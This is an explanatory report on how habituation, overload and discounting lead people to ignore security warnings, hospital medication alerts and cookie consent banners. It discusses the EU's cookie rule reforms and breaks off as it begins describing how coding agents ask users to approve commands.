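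Swiping adds little time once people have practised. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn what to do. With practice this fell to under five seconds, still three or four seconds longer than the ordinary window. At six prompts a day, three extra seconds each would add up to just under two hours a year for the account holder. Typing took longer than swiping, didn't get faster with practice and annoyed participants.

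### A replication, and what happens when mistakes cost money

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the 2014 experiment with the original software, using only the ordinary window and the swipe design. These are the shares of people who noticed the change at once, calculated from the counts that Busse and colleagues give for both experiments, with roughly 90 to 115 people in each group:

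| Windows seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

Swiping was better than the ordinary window every time, but the claim that it resists habituation didn't hold up. In 2019 its success rate fell by a third between one window and twenty, a drop probably too large to be chance. Busse and colleagues didn't repeat the type design, so the evidence that it resists habituation still comes from the original team.

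They suspected that such experiments exaggerate carelessness because participants have nothing to lose. So Busse and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,236 online workers. Each window asked whether to show a message, and participants were supposed to accept those signed by the University of Bonn and decline those signed by "Unknown". Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had collected if they accepted a message from "Unknown". (Everyone could claim the full bonus afterwards.)

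The prospect of losing money lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Seeing twenty harmless windows first, instead of one, raised that share by 16 points with the ordinary window but hardly at all with the swipe design. The swipe design did better here than in the replication, perhaps because the two experiments counted different things. The larger experiment averaged each person's choices over a long test period in which bad messages kept appearing. The replication counted only the first window that mattered after a run of harmless ones, which is closer to the account holder's situation. In the larger experiment, too, most people who lost money lost it at the first opportunity.

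Money had the effect that the reading rule would predict. Fifty cents noticeably changed people's behaviour. People who had more to lose at their first mistake were also slightly more careful afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). Users will probably scrutinise an assistant less if they don't notice any loss from its mistakes, however its prompts look.

### Ordinary notifications wear out warnings that resemble them

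Habituation spreads to similar stimuli, so people could be habituated to a warning before they ever see it. Most messages that appear on a phone are neither warnings nor check-ins, but software companies encourage developers to make them all look alike. An analysis of about 40,000 Android users found that they receive about 26 notifications a day.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small window showed their score and they had to click "continue". At one point a browser warning appeared instead, apparently triggered by the picture's website. Half saw the warning after their first picture, before any score windows. The others saw it after fifteen pictures and fourteen score windows.

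Two of the warnings looked much like the score window. The click-through rate for a request to share the user's location was about 25% when it came first and 46% after fourteen score windows. For a request to install a browser extension, the rate rose from about 25% to 39%, which was barely statistically significant. Two other messages, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs that can carry malware), looked quite different from the score window. Users weren't significantly more likely to click through either of them after fourteen score windows.

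Tiredness doesn't explain the pattern, because participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded about as fast after fourteen score windows as at the start. Habit might explain part of it. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people could have learned where to click, and a warning that resembles the score window prompts the same movement. The four messages also differed in their requests, not just their looks. Only about 3% of people clicked through the one about saving a program even at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether its unusual look protected it.

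Still, seeing fourteen harmless windows in about five minutes made people less careful with a request they hadn't seen before. Giving real decisions, such as the loan to the brother, a distinct look should therefore help, as long as the assistant doesn't use it for trivial ones too.

### Prompts that interrupt another task

People also ignore messages that arrive while they are busy with something else. In a talk summarised by the voice-security company Pindrop, Vance described experiments in which users were significantly less likely to ignore a security message when it interfered less with what they were doing. He worked with engineers on Google's Chrome team to find better moments to show messages, such as just after a video finishes or while a page is loading. The summary gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether good timing helps more or less than a changing look.

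This effect has little to do with repetition. Someone can miss the first prompt she ever receives because she is typing a message. Like overload, this effect can cause people to leave prompts unread.

Check-ins are easier to time than most security warnings. A browser has to show a certificate warning when the user opens the site, but the question about the insurance renewal can usually wait until she has finished her phone call. The assistant could also save several such questions for a quiet moment in the evening. However, Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues suggest that familiar surroundings deepen habituation, so always asking at the same time and place could make her more habituated to the questions.

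## Medication alerts in hospitals and clinics

The longest experiment on changing warnings lasted three weeks, but doctors and nurses have worked with medication alerts for decades. Many of them receive thousands of alerts a year, and a careless click can injure a patient. Hospitals therefore have long records of how people respond to prompts in real use. However, hospitals rarely change one thing at a time, so the causes of those responses are harder to separate than in a laboratory.

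### How an alert arises and what counts as an override

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known dangers. An alert interrupts the order if the software finds that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes it, or that the drug interacts badly with another prescription. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order anyway. Some systems require a reason or a password to override the most serious alerts, while others require only a click.

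Van der Sijs (2009) led the project to introduce software that issues medication alerts at a Dutch hospital. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, she reports that doctors there complained that too many alerts were useless and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them.

The software's logs can overcount or undercount overrides. They record an override even when a doctor responds to the alert by keeping the order and arranging extra blood tests. They can miss an override when a doctor withdraws an order after an alert and later enters it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors did this, so the study counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

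### Override rates then and now

The Dutch thesis includes a review that van der Sijs and three colleagues first published in 2006. In the studies they reviewed, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of alert, but only about a quarter of serious overdose alerts. Places with more alerts didn't have consistently higher override rates. In one study, 14% of orders set off an alert and clinicians overrode 94% of the alerts. In another, 30% of orders set off an alert and clinicians overrode 55%.

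Recent override rates for common alerts are still near the top of that range. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review from September 2026, reports that studies of hospital inpatients repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021, all of which the software classed as "very severe". Nearly half of the alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner.

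Doctors override some alerts with a narrower purpose less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break those drugs down. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) gives an override rate of 59.6% for alerts about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In nearly nine out of ten of those overrides, the doctor chose one of three reasons from a list: repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the patient's chart or discussing the matter with the patient. If the doctors meant to do what they selected, the alert had worked, but they had to choose something, and some may have picked whichever reason got rid of the alert fastest.

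### How many overrides are correct

Reviewers can check whether overrides are careless by reading the patients' records and judging each decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study by Slight, Nanji and others, did this for primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices' software already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides they examined to be appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

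*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported almost the opposite result for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of the 289 overrides they examined to be appropriate.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, defined here as the share of orders clinicians changed among those that needed changing. The estimate assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical and that clinicians were right whenever they accepted an alert.

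| Out of 100 alerts | Interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 22 |
| Overridden correctly | 41 | 23 |
| Overridden wrongly | 19 | 55 |
| Estimated catch rate | 68% | 28% |

The catch rates are further apart than a reader would guess from the override rates, 60% and 78%. Both catch rates are uncertain estimates. The Harvard reviewers took their sample from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may have made more mistakes than their colleagues. But some of the accepted alerts may have been wrong, which would make the true catch rates lower.

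Other studies suggest that most alerts need no action. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified a step that the doctor hadn't already taken. Harm after an override also seems uncommon. In three studies that van der Sijs and her colleagues reviewed, patients suffered adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies assessed whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

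Under the reading rule, such low rates make it rational to spend little time on an average alert. A doctor still has reason to read alerts about risks that could kill a patient, provided she can tell which alerts those are.

### Testing overload against habituation

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two explanations often lumped together as "alert fatigue". The first, which they called cognitive overload, is that clinicians receive too much information, much of it useless, and can't sort it in the time they have. This combines overload and discounting, two of the four causes of unread prompts. The second is desensitisation, another name for habituation.

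They analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software produced about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further. The reminders are more informative because the typical clinician accepted about 19% of the more than 4,000 they received each year.

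The table shows how acceptance of reminders differed between clinicians, after Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the other factors:

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats | 10% lower |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |
| More patient visits per year | No clear difference |

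These changes are relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more reminder per visit. Repeats were reminders the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and made up about a quarter of all reminders. Ancker and colleagues had not expected the result for drug alerts, and suggest that some unmeasured factor explains it, such as patients who take many drugs.

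Many repeated alerts concerned a decision the clinician had already made. Clinicians overrode repeats of a reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who has decided that a combination is safe for a patient will usually decide the same when she renews the prescription. As with Chrome's repeated certificate warnings, a high override rate can partly result from counting one decision several times.

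That explains only part of the effect of repeats. Even if clinicians had accepted only 12% of all repeats, the lower of the two rates, a five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats would reduce overall acceptance by about 3%, not the 10% in the table. Repeats may also make clinicians less receptive to new reminders, which could explain the rest. But low acceptance could instead cause both more repeats and more reminders per visit. If a clinician ignores a vaccination reminder, the patient stays unvaccinated, and the software may repeat the reminder at the next visit. The study compared averages for each clinician, so it can't rule this out.

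Two other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite make overload more plausible. In one, experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. The other tested public health messages sent by email, fax or text. The odds that recipients remembered a message fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

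Ancker and colleagues found that busier clinicians did no worse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They counted patients and visits per year, which mostly reflects how much a clinician works at the network and can't establish whether the clinician was rushed when a particular alert appeared.

The researchers tested for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders month by month. If clinicians had become habituated, acceptance should have been high at first and then fallen. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65 followed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

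This is evidence against the idea that an alert inevitably loses its effect with repetition, but six reminders is a small sample, and monthly averages could miss a decline over the first few times a reminder appeared. The clinicians were also used to thousands of similar reminders. Because habituation spreads to similar stimuli, they may already have been habituated to a new reminder when it first appeared. Ancker and colleagues similarly suggest that the clinicians in their study saw so many alerts that any further effect might have been too small to detect.

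Studies that followed other alerts over time have had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) found that overrides rose over 18 months at one hospital, especially among doctors who received more alerts. Doctors who gradually learned that the alerts were seldom useful would show the same trend. But acceptance of the gene-based painkiller alerts stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. There were only about 470 of those alerts a year in the whole study, so doctors had little chance to tire of them.

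The evidence for discounting is stronger. Doctors in the painkiller study accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken a similar painkiller before, and 96% when the patient hadn't. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, by Isaac, Weissman and Davis (2009), found an equally large difference for interaction alerts, with the odds of acceptance only 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. Doctors who had stopped noticing alerts couldn't respond so differently to the two groups of patients. The doctors in these studies seem to have judged, rightly or wrongly, that a patient who had tolerated a drug could take it again.

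Ancker's study therefore moderately supports overload and discounting. It does not prove habituation, but it does not rule it out either. For a household assistant, the study suggests first removing questions the account holder has already answered and not asking five questions at once when only one matters.

### Overriding as a habit

Baysari and colleagues have proposed that overriding alerts becomes a habit, which Ancker's study didn't test. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how, after enough false alarms, clinicians could come to override alerts automatically and so miss those that could prevent harm. Some direct evidence comes from a study in which van der Sijs and colleagues had clinicians use a simulated prescribing system under time pressure. The researchers attributed some of the clinicians' errors to automatic actions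 without conscious attention.

In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how closely habit strength is associated with dismissing alerts. They used one hospital's records of 66,049 alerts shown to 1,152 physicians, about 57 each. Habit is hard to distinguish from discounting in such records, because a physician who has dismissed an alert fifty times may have had a good reason each time. Moving the override button without changing the alert's content would help separate the two.

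The timing of an alert may matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in Ancker's study appeared at that point.

### Separating alerts by severity

Some hospitals divide their alerts into tiers so that the most dangerous drug combinations stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders. The other made no such distinction. The study covered 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

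| Alerts that clinicians complied with | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% shows only that the block worked, since clinicians couldn't override it. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Compliance with these alerts was almost three times as high at the tiered hospital. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide presenting these data, suggests that doctors there were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but Paterno and colleagues didn't assign hospitals to the two designs at random, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

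Even without severity tiers, doctors complied with the most severe alerts more than three times as often as with alerts in general. They evidently recognised some of the dangerous combinations on their own. Still, they overrode two thirds of the most severe alerts, which is a poor result if those alerts were classified correctly.

Labeling alerts by severity may not be enough to reduce overrides. Van der Sijs tested this at her hospital by adding the severity level to the text of each alert. Doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. Perhaps they felt free to skip the ones labeled less serious, which would be an improvement if the labels were accurate.

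### A block that worked too well

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Clinicians in the control group kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened.

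Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders set off 342 alerts. The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% in the control group. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so clearly better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

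The board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the group with the block had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

The trial's main measure counted every abandoned order as a success, including the orders for these four patients. Strom described this interaction as one of very few that research had shown to matter, but some patients need both drugs, including some people with HIV. After the trial, about 300 patients a year still received both at two of the university's hospitals, where a pharmacist called whenever someone ordered the combination.

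Some of the effort in such a design can be useful, as it was when people had to type out a publisher's name. But an inconvenient certification adds effort without helping the doctor see whether the patient is an exception. If a household assistant made every large transfer this difficult, the account holder might abandon a fraudulent payment, but she might also abandon a deposit on a flat that was due that day.

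### Cutting and filtering alerts

Hospitals could instead show fewer alerts, but they have found it hard to agree on which ones to remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues asked doctors from several specialties and hospital pharmacists about 24 interaction alerts that clinicians often overrode. Switching them off across the hospital was problematic because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs, and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. A surgeon may learn something from an alert that a heart specialist doesn't need. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, possibly because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology.

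When a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, the override rate can fall without anyone becoming more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after such a change, so the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. Removing half of all alerts would have exactly that effect if pharmacists would have overridden all the removed ones anyway. A better test is whether people respond differently to the same alerts once the others are gone, which Paterno tried to show with a comparison of moderately severe alerts.

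Newer systems use machine learning to select which orders trigger an alert. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes one at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older, rule-based system, and those alerts were 5 times as clinically relevant and led to "over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

The last figure is almost certainly a rate per alert. If it were a total, each new alert would have to change prescriptions about 800 times as often as an old one, which is impossible unless fewer than one in 800 of the old alerts had any effect. As a rate, it implies that the new system led to about 92% fewer prescribing changes in total and, by the same arithmetic, produced about 95% fewer relevant alerts. Doctors would be interrupted far less often, but a hospital that used only the new system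 could also lose many useful warnings.

The system may be more valuable as an addition to existing software. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, 68.2% of its alerts concerned problems that the existing software would not have flagged, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid. The study estimated how much money the alerts might save by preventing adverse events, which is weaker evidence than a count of patients spared harm. Other filters are at an earlier stage. The review of penicillin allergies mentions a prototype that reads descriptions of past reactions and outperformed ordinary allergy alerts, but only on synthetic patients.

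A pharmacist can also act as the filter. At the teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, pharmacists recommended a change in just 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. The pharmacists had picked the cases that mattered, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the override rate. But the doctors were still taking advice about their prescriptions, even though they dismissed most of the software's alerts.

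There is much less evidence on whether alerts improve patients' health than on whether they improve prescribing. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only eleven reported patient outcomes. Seven found a benefit, including fewer falls, less kidney damage and, in a randomised trial in Dutch intensive care, shorter stays. Two found no significant effect, one found more infections after surgery, and the last was Strom's trial. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

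These results mainly concern whether adding alerts helps, so they can't show that removing some of them makes patients safer. They do suggest that an alert can be worth having even if clinicians override it most of the time. If doctors override 90% of alerts and the other 10% lead them to correct a dangerous order, the alerts prevent harm, but they also interrupt doctors nine other times for each correction.

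## Cookie consent banners

Websites that ask permission to track their visitors often earn more if people accept without reading, whereas hospitals and browser makers want people to read their warnings. So visitors may accept automatically because they have answered the same question hundreds of times, or because the site has made refusing slower than accepting. Making refusal easier only addresses the second cause.

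### Why every site asks the same question

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep her logged in or save her shopping basket, while others let advertisers recognise her from one site to the next. As Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, European law requires her consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary for a service she has requested. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required this consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Scrolling past a banner or leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count as consent.

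Cookie banners reappear in large part because consent must be specific. A visitor has to agree to particular purposes and named organisations, so a "yes" on one site doesn't cover the next. The banner software checks her browser for an earlier answer and asks again if there is none or it has expired. Someone who clears her cookies to protect her privacy may also erase the record of her refusals.

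Making the consent informed is much harder. In September 2019 Nouwens and colleagues collected the banners of 680 popular websites in the UK. Sites that listed the companies involved named a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading. In the reading rule, t is then about 32 minutes and L is a loss most visitors never notice, so hardly anyone has reason to read the full text.

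### A habit learned from licence agreements

People may have learned to accept consent requests before cookie banners became common. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and buttons that indicated the choice was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. This surprised the researchers, because studies in social psychology had found that politeness makes people more willing to agree.

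The researchers attributed the result to software licence agreements, which people must accept before using a program. Users seemed to have learned to accept anything that looked like a licence agreement, and they consented more readily when the resemblance was closer. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

If they are right, people can approve their first prompt from an assistant without thinking because it resembles thousands of others, just as in *The Fog of Warnings* ordinary score windows made people less careful with a new request. But the experiment varied the dialog, not people's experience with licence agreements, so the role of that experience is an inference. A button that presents the decision as voluntary also shows people that they can refuse, and some may have refused for that reason.

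### How layout changes the answer

The largest of the experiments on cookie banners themselves ran on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports how 82,890 visitors responded to different banners. The software assigned the versions in turn, one per visitor.

The first experiment tested six positions for a simple banner that offered "accept" and "decline". In the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The corner banner was more likely to cover text visitors wanted to read, so they had to click to get rid of it. The higher response rate probably doesn't mean that they thought harder about the banner.

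The second experiment varied the number of choices and whether the banner favoured one of them. When it offered two equally prominent buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. Other versions let them allow or refuse cookies by category, such as marketing or analytics. Here the result depended almost entirely on whether the boxes were already ticked when the banner appeared. Utz and colleagues compared their results with about three million answers from sites that used Cookiebot, a commercial banner service. The table shows the share of visitors who accepted every category, among those who accepted or declined all of them:

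| | Boxes empty at first | Boxes ticked at first |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Sites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

If these answers had reflected what visitors wanted, the two figures in each row would be similar. But on the German site, the default determined the result for about 83 of every 100 visitors in the comparison. The Cookiebot figures show the same pattern, though they are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the defaults at random.

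Wording mattered much less in the third experiment. Whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data" made only a small difference, and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on how many visitors responded.

Nouwens and colleagues tested what happens when refusing takes longer. They recruited 40 people in the United States, most of them students, and installed a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on roughly every fourth page. Each participant answered 32 pop-ups, four for each of eight designs, over four days to three weeks. The researchers varied the order of the designs to keep order effects from distorting the comparison.

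When "reject all" was missing from the first page, the share of people who accepted everything rose by 22 percentage points for a pop-up that blocked the page and by 23 points for a banner that didn't. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but 93.1% of their interactions never went past the first. Adding the list of purposes or companies to the first page lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 points.

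Real banners usually made refusing harder than accepting. Of the 680 British sites, half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let visitors refuse everything in as few clicks as it took to accept. According to *Cookiescanner* (2023), Google was fined 150 million euros for hiding the option to refuse behind a second page.

A banner's layout can also lead people to give consent they later regret. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, gave some of their 150 student participants a highlighted button that selected every purpose at once. These students accepted more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

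### Repetition or slow refusal

The German and American experiments can isolate the effect of layout. Utz and colleagues divided the versions evenly among visitors, and Nouwens and colleagues showed every design to every participant, so past exposure to banners can't easily explain differences in consent between layouts. Removing a button raised acceptance by 22 points, although people were no more tired of banners than before.

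Neither study can isolate the effect of repetition, because neither varied how many banners people had already seen. Nouwens and colleagues came closest, since their participants answered 32 pop-ups, but they don't compare early answers with late ones. A better test would give some people two banners and others two hundred, all with an equally quick way to refuse, and then show everyone a request that most would want to reject.

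Some indirect evidence suggests that people skip the details even without years of practice. The American participants lived outside the reach of the GDPR and had presumably seen fewer cookie banners than Europeans. Although the researchers had asked them to answer according to their preferences, they chose specific purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. They may have picked up the habit from licence agreements, or found the choice too unimportant to spend time on.

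Utz and colleagues asked 61 visitors why they had clicked on the banner and let them give several reasons. Of these visitors, 44 said it annoyed them, 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise and 13 said they had clicked out of habit. The figure for habit may be too low, because people often don't notice their own automatic behaviour. Only 110 of the tens of thousands of visitors completed the survey, so even the ranking of the reasons is uncertain.

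Many people also doubted that their answer mattered. Of 94 who said what they thought would happen if they declined, 28 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected it to behave as if they had accepted. Those 12 were right about some sites. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 sites in which 12.3% registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Doubting that an answer matters is discounting, and a quicker way to refuse won't help if the site ignores the refusal.

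Utz and colleagues found that about as many visitors declined when they had to untick five or six boxes as when they could press a single "decline" button. Those boxes were visible from the start, whereas the American participants had to look for the option to refuse on another page, and some of them complained that the pop-up had forced them to accept. Hiding the option to refuse may therefore deter more people than requiring extra clicks.

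An assistant could produce the same effect unintentionally. If "Shall I go ahead?" comes with a large "yes" but "change something" is in a menu, the account holder will probably approve too much from the first day. Her approval rate would look like a sign of fatigue, even though she hadn't had time to tire of the check-ins.

### The European Union's proposal

People face so many requests for consent that their consent no longer expresses a decision, a problem privacy lawyers and regulators call consent fatigue. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the cookie rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Maruccia's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created*, the proposal would let people accept or refuse with one click and require websites to respect the answer for at least six months. Eventually, people would set their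 preferences in the browser.

A new Article 88b would have made those preferences binding. According to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, an article on the German digital rights news site Netzpolitik, a browser, operating system or specialised program would send each website a machine-readable signal with the user's choice. The website would have to obey it instead of showing a banner. News media would be exempt because they depend on advertising. Netzpolitik says users would choose separately for each website and could not refuse all tracking everywhere, but other accounts describe a preference that people set once for all sites.

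On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its own version. It removed the browser preferences "entirely", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an article by a law firm. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* describes what the Council's text contains on refusals:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with one click | Yes | Yes, or an equally simple method |
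| Pause before a site may ask again after a refusal | At least six months | At least four months |
| Binding preferences in the browser | Yes, except for news media | No |

The Council also wants to exempt more cookies from consent, including some that measure audiences or keep a device secure, which would remove some banners altogether. Netzpolitik reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, which voted against the Council's position, considered even four months too long and wanted three.

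None of this was law by December 2026. The Council had only settled its negotiating position, and talks with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament settles its own, which Netzpolitik expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament submitted 1,840 amendments within eight months of the proposal, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*. On 29 June 2026, the EU adopted the part of the package that amends its AI Act, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. That part is already in force, but it doesn't change the cookie rules.

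### One standing choice instead of many small ones

The simplest argument for a browser preference is that it saves time. Visitors to the German site typically took four to five seconds to answer a simple banner. At that rate, someone who meets five banners a day would spend about two and a quarter hours a year on them. She could instead spend twenty minutes once learning what tracking involves and making a decision she would stand by.

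People who delegated their consent choices would lose little of the detail that the law requires, because people hardly use it. Only 17 of 1,280 answers were specific, which Nouwens and colleagues take as a reason to let people delegate such choices, for example to their browser or a knowledgeable friend. They add that browser settings would have to be legally binding. The advertising industry's response to "Do Not Track" supports this condition, because it ignored the signal after some browsers introduced it more than 15 years ago.

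Parts of the United States already have a binding signal. In *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (2026), Kollnig points to the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that lets people refuse the sale or sharing of their data. Twelve US states require websites to respect it, and California will require every browser to offer such a signal by January 2027. Kollnig, who has worked on such technology, argues that online advertising has not collapsed as a result. The American signal covers less than European consent does, so its success doesn't guarantee the same outcome in Europe.

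Opponents of the browser preferences worry about control and lost revenue. In *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026), the European Publishers Council welcomed their removal, arguing that they would have given browser makers more power over publishers' relations with their readers. Google warned that advertising revenue would fall sharply, but PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that a study of the possible losses was produced for Google. The privacy organisation noyb objects that Google's lobbying paper assumed a central switch for turning off all advertising, which the Commission had never proposed.

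According to newmoney's *Ο GR.EC.A. στηρίζει την ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για τη διαγραφή του άρθρου 88b*, a Greek association of online retailers argues that general consent given in a browser may not meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific and informed. This is a good argument against a standing "yes", since people can't know in advance what every future website will do with their data, but it has less force against a standing "no", which doesn't expose them to unknown uses. It is also an odd defence of the current banners, because few people read them.

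A standing choice also makes the default more important. A pre-ticked box on one website affects only its visitors, but a preset in a popular browser could determine consent for millions of people who never open the settings. To record a real decision, the browser has to prompt users to choose, with neither answer selected beforehand.

Even a deliberate choice can go out of date. When Chrome repeated a certificate warning after a month, a quarter of the people who had dismissed it heeded it the second time. Cookie preferences may not change at the same rate, but an occasional reminder would let people correct an old answer without returning to a banner on every site.

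How much a person loses by giving one answer for every case depends on how similar the cases are. Someone who objects to advertising profiles probably objects to them on both a weather site and a recipe site. But eight of the American participants based their answers on how much they trusted the site or the companies and how sensitive the data was. The household's account holder could decide once that spare cash above a certain amount goes into savings. A rule about lending money to relatives would be much harder to write, because her answer may depend on which relative is asking and why.

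## Approving the commands and the code of AI agents

Coding agents write and change software for their users, who approve nearly every command the agents propose. This happens even though the companies behind the agents, unlike websites that profit when visitors accept without reading, gain nothing when a careless approval wipes a user's files. Of the prompts researchers have studied, these are most like a household assistant's check-ins, because the software chooses an action itself and interrupts a person many times a day for approval.

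### How a coding agent asks for permission

A developer describes a task in ordinary words, such as repairing a login page. The agent then reads some files, chooses a next step, carries it out, looks at the result and chooses again. Many of these steps are shell commands, lines of text that instruct the computer's operating system. A shell command can run a program's tests, but it can also delete a folder or upload a file of passwords.

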